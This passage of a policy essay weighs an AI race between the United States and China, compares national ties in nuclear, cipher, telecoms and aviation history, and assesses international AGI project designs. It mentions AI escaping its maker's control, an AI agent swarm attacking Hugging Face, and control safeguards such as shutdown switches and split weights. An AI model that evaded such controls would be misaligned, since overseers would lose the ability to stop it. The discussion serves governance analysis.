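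Supporters only have to show that the United States has better checks on power than its rival, not that it is a model democracy. There is evidence for this: Anthropic could fight its government in court, and Manus could not. But those checks mainly protect people and companies inside the country, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June 2026, so the premise is more convincing for Americans than for everyone else.

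### China's claim to responsible leadership

China also presents itself as a responsible leader in AI, but it puts more emphasis on sharing the technology than on the time a lead provides. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai is meant to put this into practice.

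Chinese state media made the same case in September 2026. The Global Times said that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. China Daily wrote that a safety framework without China is "not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China Daily also called for cooperation where neither the United States nor China can manage the consequences alone.

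Chinese authorities appear to take the danger seriously, since China's standards agency, working with its internet regulator, has warned that AI may go beyond human control. But China is behind at the frontier, so it has no lead that would give it extra time for safety work. As a follower, it could learn from American accidents before building similar systems. ChinaTalk, however, cites evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush to release models.

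The Chinese government has ample power to enforce its rules, as the Manus case showed, but outsiders can do little to check how officials apply them. When developers publish a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, and no government can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

China's claim that it would use the power better is strongest in poorer countries, which can run its free models cheaply and without fear that an American order will cut off their access. But the limits on foreign access that Beijing has discussed, and its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, are hard to reconcile with equal rights for all. The worry about concentrated power also applies more strongly to China, where neither courts nor elections can remove the ruling party.

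### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, especially if the AI might disable the rival's nuclear deterrent. An AI that could defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its maker if it escaped control.

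Katzke and Futerman think a country could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rival did not understand what was at stake, could not detect the project, or expected to win the race itself. An unaware rival would not be racing, so there would be no reason to race against it. A project of this size would be hard to hide. A rival that expected to win would have to be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

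They compare the situation to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs for one state, arranged to match their description, are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still make an agreement work.

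The low threshold depends on the assumption that a race is almost as bad as losing one. If holding back while the rival races is worth −50 instead of 0, a state should hold back only if it is more than 86 per cent confident that the rival will too. If winning alone is worth more than 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear defeat much more than these payoffs suggest. Katzke and Futerman can reply that war or an uncontrolled AI would be as bad as defeat, so the disagreement is about how likely a race is to end in either.

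Their paper includes an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds superintelligence. An agreement that reduced the chance of Chinese development below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

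Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such an agreement because the huge data centres would be visible and the project would be separate from the civilian economy. They acknowledge that training spread over many sites would be harder to monitor. The separation already looks doubtful. Claude, which Anthropic sells to the public, writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's systems, so a commercial company is already working towards AI that builds its successors.

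*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither argument rules out every kind of national leadership. Katzke and Futerman say explicitly that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. This would allow chip controls and better security, though seeking an advantage is hard to separate from racing when leading companies are trying to build superintelligence.

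### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, argue that a state racing for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps or loses control of the AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and bombing data centres if necessary. They expect this threat to deter each side from making a bid for dominance.

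"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the AI powers already deter one another from seeking dominance, because each can sabotage its rivals' AI projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. To keep deterrence stable, it recommends that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build AI data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. It also supports national strength, and recommends that states make chips at home, adopt AI in their armed forces and keep it from terrorists.

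A lead may be too long as well as too short. A lead of a few months leaves little time for safety work, but one that looks decisive may give the rival a reason to attack. Protecting models from theft could add to this danger, because the same defences keep out saboteurs, and a rival that can't sabotage a project might use missiles instead.

But rivals may not carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. It would also be hard to know when to strike, because progress inside a data centre has no threshold as obvious as a missile launch. A government that struck too early could start the war it was trying to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would already make a crisis over Taiwan more likely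 to end in war.

### Amodei's plan of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei still supported an American lead but asked the United States to use some of it to slow down. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he thought the extra time would be useful. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

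His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Developers give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that others can check their safety promises.
- Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

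Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step addresses the problem that competing American companies share a lead that none of them can use alone. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down by themselves. He therefore wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying, which would lengthen the lead and give everyone who shares it more time.

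Company heads Sam Altman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) supported the proposal, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Trump rejected it, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, doubted that it would happen with both governments against it.

In China, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily saw it as an attempt to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. Those papers speak for the Chinese state, but their complaint points to a real difficulty. Chinese officials objected in Geneva in 2024 to the same chip controls that would give Americans more time. In a reader's letter in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy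 adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate.

Amodei might answer that a rival has more reason to negotiate if it can't expect to overtake the leader. That is possible, but the rival could also conclude that an agreement would make its inferior position permanent. China would be more likely to believe in American restraint if it could see American developers slow down first.

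Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. In his sequel, Amodei again calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei acknowledges and that the danger from China is manageable. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

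## How national ties worked in earlier strategic technologies

The other reply to the argument for concern is that governments have always had close ties to strategic technologies, and rivals cooperated anyway. We can test this against nuclear technology, cipher machines, telecoms equipment and civil aircraft by asking how close the tie was in each case, what cooperation survived, what made it possible and how long it took. Four famous cases can't show what usually happens, but they can refute the claim that national ties always prevent cooperation, or the claim that they never do.

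### The American law that cut off Britain

The US government ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, so the technology was tied directly to the state. Britain, the junior partner, had been the first country to decide to build a bomb, in September 1941, but could not spare the steel or the skilled workers. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two governments pooled their work and each promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent.

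Three years later, in August 1946, the American Atomic Energy Act ended the partnership. It created a class of secrets called "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military knowledge, and passing them on could carry the death penalty. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the bill at first allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. But in February 1946, while Congress was considering it, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, dates the secrecy provision to April.

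In the same month, Britain tried to keep the wartime arrangement going. U.S. State Department records show that the American members of the joint committee refused because Article 102 of the UN Charter would have required the two countries to register a new agreement. Congress knew little about the arrangement it was ending, and its atomic energy committee still had not heard of the Quebec Agreement in January 1947.

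A compromise later gave Britain some technical information and the United States more uranium. Hopes of a joint weapons programme ended in February 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy.

By then Britain was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it," the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told a secret meeting. The government had already made plans for plutonium in September 1945, so it might have built a bomb even if the Act had not passed. Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after the first Soviet satellites had alarmed Washington. Congress then let the US government share weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, so Britain regained American help partly because it had built a bomb without it. The two countries' 1958 agreement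 is still in force, and in 2024 they removed its expiry date.

The Act is the strongest evidence in the nuclear record for the critics of national ties. Under it, a state with complete control of a technology shut out its closest ally for twelve years, even though the two were not hostile to each other. Rivalry with the Soviet Union partly explains the exclusion, because Fuchs had given the Soviets material from Los Alamos, the main American weapons laboratory.

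### From the Baruch Plan to the hotline

In the summer of 1946, while Congress was finishing the secrecy law, the United States also offered to scrap its nuclear arsenal, then the only one in the world, once an international agency for atomic energy was working. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the UN, proposed that the agency control every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to the separation of material for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this period that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

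The Baruch Plan failed over the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections before the United States disarmed, but it wanted the American bombs destroyed first. It tested its own bomb in 1949. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the UN's atomic energy commission closed in 1952 and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, was much weaker.

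The American government's control of its laboratories made this offer possible and did not cause its failure. Truman could propose to hand over the whole atomic industry only because the state owned it. An American president who wanted to place OpenAI and Google under an international agency would first have to buy them or get a law passed.

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under supervision, hoping to prevent its uncontrolled spread. The Soviet Union was suspicious but soon launched a similar programme, and thousands of scientists exchanged civilian research at conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958. Mao Zedong thought Eisenhower's proposal was hypocritical propaganda. China did not join the IAEA until 1984 (Hecker, 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*).

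During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost half a day to receive and decode one long message from Moscow. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up the first direct line between the White House and the Kremlin, and opened it that August. It linked teleprinters, not telephones, and used a Norwegian cipher machine with single-use key tapes. Each country made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its best ciphers or rely on the other's.

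The hotline worked because the two sides could use it without sharing any weapons technology. Permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without a code from setting off a nuclear weapon, are a harder case. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on these locks as a precedent for making a competitor safer in one's own interest. Unlike the locks, which do not make a bomb more powerful, safety work can make AI more capable, so RAND thinks incident reporting is a safer subject for cooperation with China. The United States and China chose incident reporting for their channel in September 2026.

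### Weapons scientists who worked with rivals

The closest cooperation between nuclear rivals came after the Cold War. In 1990 a Soviet official invited American weapons scientists to the secret cities where the Soviet Union designed its bombs. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos, struggled to get Washington's permission to talk to the Soviet scientists and won over the energy secretary only in December 1991, according to Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Nuclear cooperation essential* reports that the directors of two American and two Russian weapons laboratories visited one another in February 1992, less than two months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

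The scientists started with basic physics and moved on to the safety of weapons and the protection of nuclear material. Hecker writes in his *Epilogue* to a collection of participants' memoirs that Russia's nuclear complex had no disaster and that nobody stole or sold a weapon. He gives the joint work much of the credit, but he helped to lead it, and nobody can know how many disasters would have happened without it.

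All the scientists worked for their states, and by his account they found each other equally patriotic. They could cooperate because their leaders permitted it and both governments saw a common danger. Cooperation waned in the 2000s as the governments' priorities diverged. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, both governments refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists, even though the dispute was unrelated to the programme and the two sides had built trust over more than twenty years.

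Cooperation with China followed a similar course. Chinese scientists began to visit American laboratories in the 1970s, and one guest in Washington in 1979 turned out to be a founder of the Chinese bomb programme. He met Harold Agnew, then at Los Alamos, who later became the first Westerner to see China's nuclear test site. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories stopped in the late 1990s amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. In 2016 the two countries opened a centre for nuclear security near Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official work there, according to NTI (2026), an American nuclear threat organisation. Non-governmental experts did meet at the centre in July 2026.

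Hecker thinks nuclear safety cooperation gave China a modern regulator and better protection of its nuclear materials. He also thinks Americans overrate the role of theft in China's success, and he notes that China is becoming a near-equal nuclear power. The cooperation made Chinese reactors and materials safer but did not slow the growth of the arsenal.

### Crypto AG, the supplier that spies owned

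A company's tie to a nation can also be secret. Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor of cipher machines, founded Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. He had an understanding with American intelligence to sell strong machines to Switzerland, Sweden and NATO members and weak ones to everyone else. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's intelligence service, secretly bought the company in equal shares, and the CIA became sole owner in 1994, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*.

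*Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, counts more than sixty countries as customers of Crypto AG, while Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair* reports that the CIA and West Germany's BND could read messages from over a hundred. This access was very valuable to the two governments, which followed the plans of Iran and Libya and learned about the Libyan attack on a Berlin discotheque in 1986. The tie helped the allied agencies cooperate, but they deceived the customers whose purchases paid for it.

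Crypto AG's secret leaked several times. A former engineer told Swiss officials in the 1970s that the machines were weak. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, and held him for nine months. He said afterwards that the Iranians had suspected a back door for American intelligence. A Swiss journalist published a book about it in 1994. The company still kept selling machines until it was broken up in 2018, two years before a leaked CIA history confirmed the story. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people had long known about the back doors and that only the documents were new.

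Governments said very little in 2020. Swissinfo suggests that complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. Their silence doesn't show that they still trusted such suppliers, and two of the most important targets, China and the Soviet Union, had been too suspicious to buy. Many of the others had few experts and no obviously safer supplier.

Switzerland suffered more visible damage because Crypto AG had sold its products partly on Swiss neutrality. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, which oversees intelligence for the Swiss parliament, found in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that the country's foreign intelligence service had known about the company's foreign ownership since 1993. Swissinfo reported that the ministers then in office learned of it only in autumn 2019. When Switzerland held back export licences for a successor company, Sweden, which depended on the equipment, cancelled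 a celebration of a hundred years of diplomatic relations.

The longer-term remedy for distrust was to make the product easier to check. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new cipher and to attack one another's designs in public. The winning design, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard and is used almost everywhere, including in China. Because the design was tested in public, customers can use it without having to trust the US government.

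Distrust lasted where the designer was an intelligence agency. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) had put a back door into a random number generator that NIST had adopted as a standard. The NSA then proposed two new ciphers to ISO. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from American allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were resisting them, and ISO dropped the ciphers in 2018. Even allies opposed the ciphers because of their origin, though nobody had shown that they contained a flaw.

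### Huawei and 5G

Huawei's tie to the Chinese state is public but hard to measure. The company says its employees own it, but Chinese intelligence law applies to it, and the state has supported its growth by extending credit to its foreign customers. Western officials feared that Beijing could order Huawei to spy through its network equipment or switch the equipment off. American officials said in 2020 that Huawei could secretly access mobile networks. They published no proof, and Huawei denied the claim.

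Britain tried to manage the risk by testing. From 2010, a centre near Oxford examined Huawei's equipment and source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and British officials oversaw it. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious faults and could offer only limited assurance about security. The board attributed the faults to poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them.

In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. It reversed this decision in July, after the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials thought Huawei would have to replace familiar parts with ones they did not understand. Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government estimated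 the cost at up to £2 billion. Ten years of inspection had kept Huawei in the British market while relations were tolerable, but that arrangement ended because the United States used its control over chip technology.

Other exclusions had less to do with testing. Australia excluded Huawei in 2018 because it considered suppliers subject to a foreign government's orders too risky. Sweden excluded it in 2020, over the objections of Ericsson's chief executive, who expected retaliation against his own company. In China Mobile's next large round of 5G orders, Ericsson's share fell from about 11 per cent to 2. China had come to associate the company with Swedish policy, which Ericsson had not wanted.

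The common technical standard survived all this. Standards bodies from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India have worked together since 1998 in a partnership called 3GPP. Third-generation mobile networks had three main standards, one of them Chinese. Fifth-generation networks have a single standard, which Huawei's engineers helped write.

Politics did disrupt the work. After the United States put Huawei on an export blacklist in May 2019, American companies feared that discussing technology with it at standards meetings would be illegal, and some engineers held back. The IEEE, an engineers' association based in New York, barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers but lifted the ban within days. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed companies to share technology with Huawei for standards work, because American absence was giving others more influence over standards.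 The standard survived because manufacturers and operators profit from a single world market. A shared standard lets equipment connect but does not oblige anyone to trust the company that makes it.

### Civil aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have always had national ties. Boeing is a large defence contractor. France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of Airbus, and the Chinese state owns COMAC. The United States and the European Union fought over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus for 17 years before a truce in 2021, but during those years they accepted many of each other's safety findings.

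The shared rules for civil aviation date from the Chicago Convention of 1944, which set up the International Civil Aviation Organization, now a UN agency. The Soviet Union joined in 1970 and communist China took part from 1974, so it took about thirty years to include the main rivals. After an accident, the country where it happened leads the inquiry, and the country that designed the aircraft has the right to take part. Investigators look for causes and do not assign blame, which makes it easier for a government to admit that its manufacturer was at fault.

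China's record suggests that a state can own a manufacturer and still enforce safety. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Schmidt Sciences quotes, was puzzled to find that China often led the world on measures of safety in civil aviation and nuclear power. The aviation record, however, mostly reflects how China operates foreign-built aircraft.

The system's hardest recent test began on 29 October 2018, when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. Software that relied on one faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Foreign regulators also let it fly because they relied on the FAA's judgement.

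A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA still saw no basis for grounding it. The United States grounded it on 13 March, a few hours after Canada. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France, rather than the United States, to be read.

Foreign regulators could close their airspace to the aircraft without Boeing's data or Washington's consent, because they had the legal authority and a public crash to justify using it. The episode also shows a weakness in accepting another country's tests. Regulators around the world had saved effort by relying on the FAA's work instead of repeating it, and so had adopted its mistake.

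The FAA then invited nine foreign authorities, including China's, to review how it had approved the aircraft, even though the United States and China were in a trade war. Their report found that the FAA had known too little about the software. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, but Europe waited until January 2021 to check the changes itself. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023, and outsiders could not tell how much of China's delay was due to caution or politics.

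National ties were probably not the main cause of the FAA's slowness. It had let Boeing employees do much of the certification, partly to save money, and any regulator can come to depend on the company it supervises. But a government that wants its manufacturer to win sales abroad has one more reason to overlook that dependence.

### When ties loosened and when they hardened

The older technologies have a much longer record than AI on whether the effects of national ties last:

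| Relationship | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US and British nuclear weapons work | Cut off in 1946, restored in 1958 | 12 years apart |
| US and Soviet governments | First Soviet bomb in 1949, hotline in 1963 | 14 years |
| US and Russian weapons laboratories | Cooperation from 1992 to 2014 | 22 years together, 12 apart so far |
| Crypto AG and the CIA | Secret ownership from 1970 to 2018 | 48 years |
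| Huawei in British networks | Special testing from 2010, ban in 2020, removal by 2027 | 10 years of testing, 7 to remove |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Second crash to American grounding | 3 days |

In most of these cases, the national tie hardly loosened, but governments changed how much cooperation they allowed. The US and Russian governments still control their weapons laboratories, and "restricted data" is still a legal category.

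Governments allowed more cooperation after a shared scare, as with the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and the Soviet collapse in 1991, or when the excluded country had acquired the technology anyway, as Britain had with nuclear weapons. Commercial interest also helped. American export law treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996, and Washington relaxed its controls in 2000, when software companies were losing foreign customers to suppliers without such limits. Relations hardened after spying scandals and after conflicts unrelated to the technology. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions stopped Boeing and Airbus from supplying parts to Russian airlines, and Russia lost its seat on the governing council of the UN's aviation agency that autumn.

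The effects of a national tie can last for decades, but neither those effects nor cooperation between countries is permanent. The arrangements that lasted longest were regular, useful to both sides and narrow in purpose. The hotline between Washington and Moscow remained in use after the Soviet Union collapsed, while the laboratory exchanges, which involved much more trust, ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

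### Normal ties that did harm

The second reply is right that national ties are normal and that cooperation survived in some form each time. The main powers kept tight control of all four of these technologies. National ties were not the only option, since many countries jointly owned Intelsat, which ran communications satellites, from 1964.

These ties still did harm. In 1946 Britain lost access to nuclear research it had helped to start. Crypto AG's customers paid for machines that exposed their secrets, and British phone companies had to remove Huawei equipment that no one had shown to contain a back door. Most of the harm fell on foreigners, few of whom had a say in the decisions. The benefits went mainly to the state that held the tie, so people there could sincerely believe the arrangement worked well.

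The cases also undermine the stronger version of the critics' claim, because rivals cooperated on safety despite national ties. American and Soviet officials set up a hotline while their governments owned every warhead design, and Chinese officials reviewed Boeing's software during a trade war. As in AI, the clearest harm from national ties was to relations among allies, as in the break with Britain and the allies' refusal to accept the NSA's ciphers.

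### Where AI differs

Private companies lead in AI, which weakens the comparison with the bomb and strengthens those with telecoms and aviation. In 1963 two governments could make promises about warheads because they owned them. AI developers are more like Boeing or Huawei, with shareholders, foreign customers and a commercial reason to want common rules. But private ownership doesn't always prevent state control. A private Australian company developed a method of enriching uranium with lasers, and in 2001 the US government classified it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* asks whether the company would have tried to take the method to another country if Washington had refused to license a plant. The AI company Manus made a similar move, from China to Singapore, but Beijing still stopped its sale.

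A trained model is also much easier to copy than a bomb or an aircraft, which weakens the comparison with nuclear control. The American plan of 1946 relied on controlling physical materials and, as Restricted Data stresses, explicitly not on secrecy. Inspectors can count uranium but not the copies of a file. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but running a stolen model takes far fewer of them than training it did. Because models are easy to copy, a developer's national tie may also constrain its customers less. Crypto AG's customers had to trust the factory in Zug, whereas people who download an open model can at least keep their copy out of its maker's reach.

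AI's many uses weaken the comparison with all four cases, though least with cipher machines. Aviation regulators share the clear goal of preventing crashes, and a 5G standard only has to define how devices exchange signals. Eisenhower's programme could share reactors and medical isotopes while keeping bomb designs secret, although the line between them was never perfect. An AI model that helps a hospital find flaws in its own software can also help an army find flaws in someone else's. Encryption had the same problem, since the same cipher can protect banks and armies. The American government eventually gave up most of its control over encryption, but that meant losing the ability to read messages, and AI could give a state much more than that.

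The speed of AI development weakens the comparison further, because cooperation in the earlier cases usually took longer than AI may allow. In the twelve years that Britain waited, the United States went from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. Frontier AI went from GPT-3 to models that write most of their developers' code in about half that time. Governments can move faster after a fright, as they did when they agreed on the hotline in eight months. But BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that the world had seen what nuclear weapons do to cities before governments tried to control them, and that future technologies may not give such a vivid warning first. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a milder warning, since nobody died, and Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel two months later.

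Finally, AI is hard to check, which weakens the comparison with aviation and strengthens the one with Huawei. Crash investigators can recover a flight recorder and find the sensor that failed. The British centre had Huawei's source code and still could not confirm that the same code was running in British networks. AI testers are worse off in one respect, because even with a model's complete weights they cannot read what the model will do. Open ciphers regained foreigners' trust because anyone could examine them, and no one can yet examine a model that thoroughly. Until someone can, foreign governments are likely to judge models partly by who made them, as they judged Huawei and the NSA's ciphers.

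## What could take the place of developers tied to one nation

If foreign governments judge AI models partly by who made them, one remedy is to change who makes them. But the harm from national ties is a reason to cut them only if something better can replace them. The candidates are a developer loyal to no state, an international project, a single merged project within one country or alliance, many developers tied to many states, and national developers under outside checks. The same questions apply to each. Who could hold the developer to account, and would that include people abroad? Could it protect its models from theft? Could the arrangement stop rivals from racing? Could anyone set it up in the next few years?

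### A developer loyal to no state

A company with shareholders in forty countries still has to obey the governments of the countries where its computers are and where its staff live. Moving to sea or into orbit wouldn't free it from national control, because international law places a ship on the high seas under the country whose flag it flies, and a satellite under the country that registered it. A developer beyond American jurisdiction would also need advanced chips, and the US government controls even those that foreign factories make with American technology. It used this power against Huawei in 2020.

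A developer could split its work among several countries so that no single government could shut down all of it. But each government could stop the part in its own country, so the company would have to obey orders from more governments than before.

Treaties can free an organisation from its host's control. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory on the border of Switzerland and France, is immune from most legal proceedings in both countries, but it still answers to its member states. A private developer with the same immunity would answer only to its owners and customers. Nobody could sue it for harm, and no government could require it to report accidents, a duty that an incident channel depends on. It would also have to defend itself against foreign intelligence services without help from a domestic one. A stateless developer is therefore close to impossible, and it would probably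 be less safe than a national one.

Published model weights already give users much of the independence that people want a stateless developer to provide, but a developer that publishes its weights can no longer keep them secret or recall them.

### CERN and Intelsat as models

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" admire how CERN got governments to pay jointly for machines that few could afford alone. Each member state has one vote in its council, and its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. An AI project like this would give small countries a real say. It would suit safety research very well but frontier models badly, because publishing everything would help people who want to misuse them. The name is also used for more modest plans. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called a scheme for large computing centres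 "akin to a CERN for AI", although separate companies and researchers would use the centres.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar wrote *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They prefer Intelsat to CERN as a precedent for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. They expect AGI's uses to be mainly commercial, like those of Intelsat's satellites, whereas CERN does basic science.

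#### How the United States shared control of satellites

In 1961 the United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own satellite network, but officials feared it would become a monopoly and neglect developing countries, where they hoped to compete with the Soviet Union for influence. Congress responded in 1962 by creating COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other nations. Telecommunications companies and the public each held half its shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

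Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the system, with COMSAT as its manager. Members invested capital and paid for the service. In return they received a share of the proceeds and free access to the inventions. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members would reduce that share, but never below 50.5 per cent.

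The Americans could block any decision, but to pass fourteen important kinds they needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over matters such as the budget or a launch lasted 60 days, the Americans needed only 8.5 per cent more, and the Europeans could no longer block the decision. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

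Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. MacAskill and Hadshar attribute the speed partly to the small number of negotiators and partly to the temporary terms. The Europeans accepted American dominance because they lacked the technology to compete and could renegotiate later. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and required COMSAT to give up management by 1979.

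The Intelsat case shows that a leading country may share control of a strategic technology without being forced to. The United States had already ordered the first satellite before its partners signed. But it shared control with allies to beat a rival, and the Soviet Union set up a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small, which was lucky for Intelsat and had little to do with Intelsat's voting rules. American export law also made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes, a problem an AI project would face far more often.

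#### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill based a draft treaty on the precedent in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to develop the AI, and ban frontier training outside the project.

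| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Manager or developer | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition | Companies under contract |
| Rival systems | Not allowed to members | Allowed under a set procedure | Members stop frontier training of their own |

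The United States could settle most questions alone with its 52 per cent share, and the other eight founders, with 15 per cent between them, could decide nothing without it. Decisions on a model's basic goals, its deployment or the release of its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If votes simply follow these shares, all nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass such a decision. The United States would therefore need almost every other founder, or support from countries that joined later.

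MacAskill also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights and have leaders with access to switches that shut the data centres down. These safeguards are much better protection than a promise, though a host government with soldiers in the building might disconnect a switch. One discontented founder could also use the switches to stop everyone's work.

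Security against theft is harder to judge. A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multinational project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. The case of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who belonged to the British programme, lends some support to this concern. Splitting the weights would make the finished model harder to steal, but it wouldn't stop someone from passing on what they remember about how the researchers trained it.

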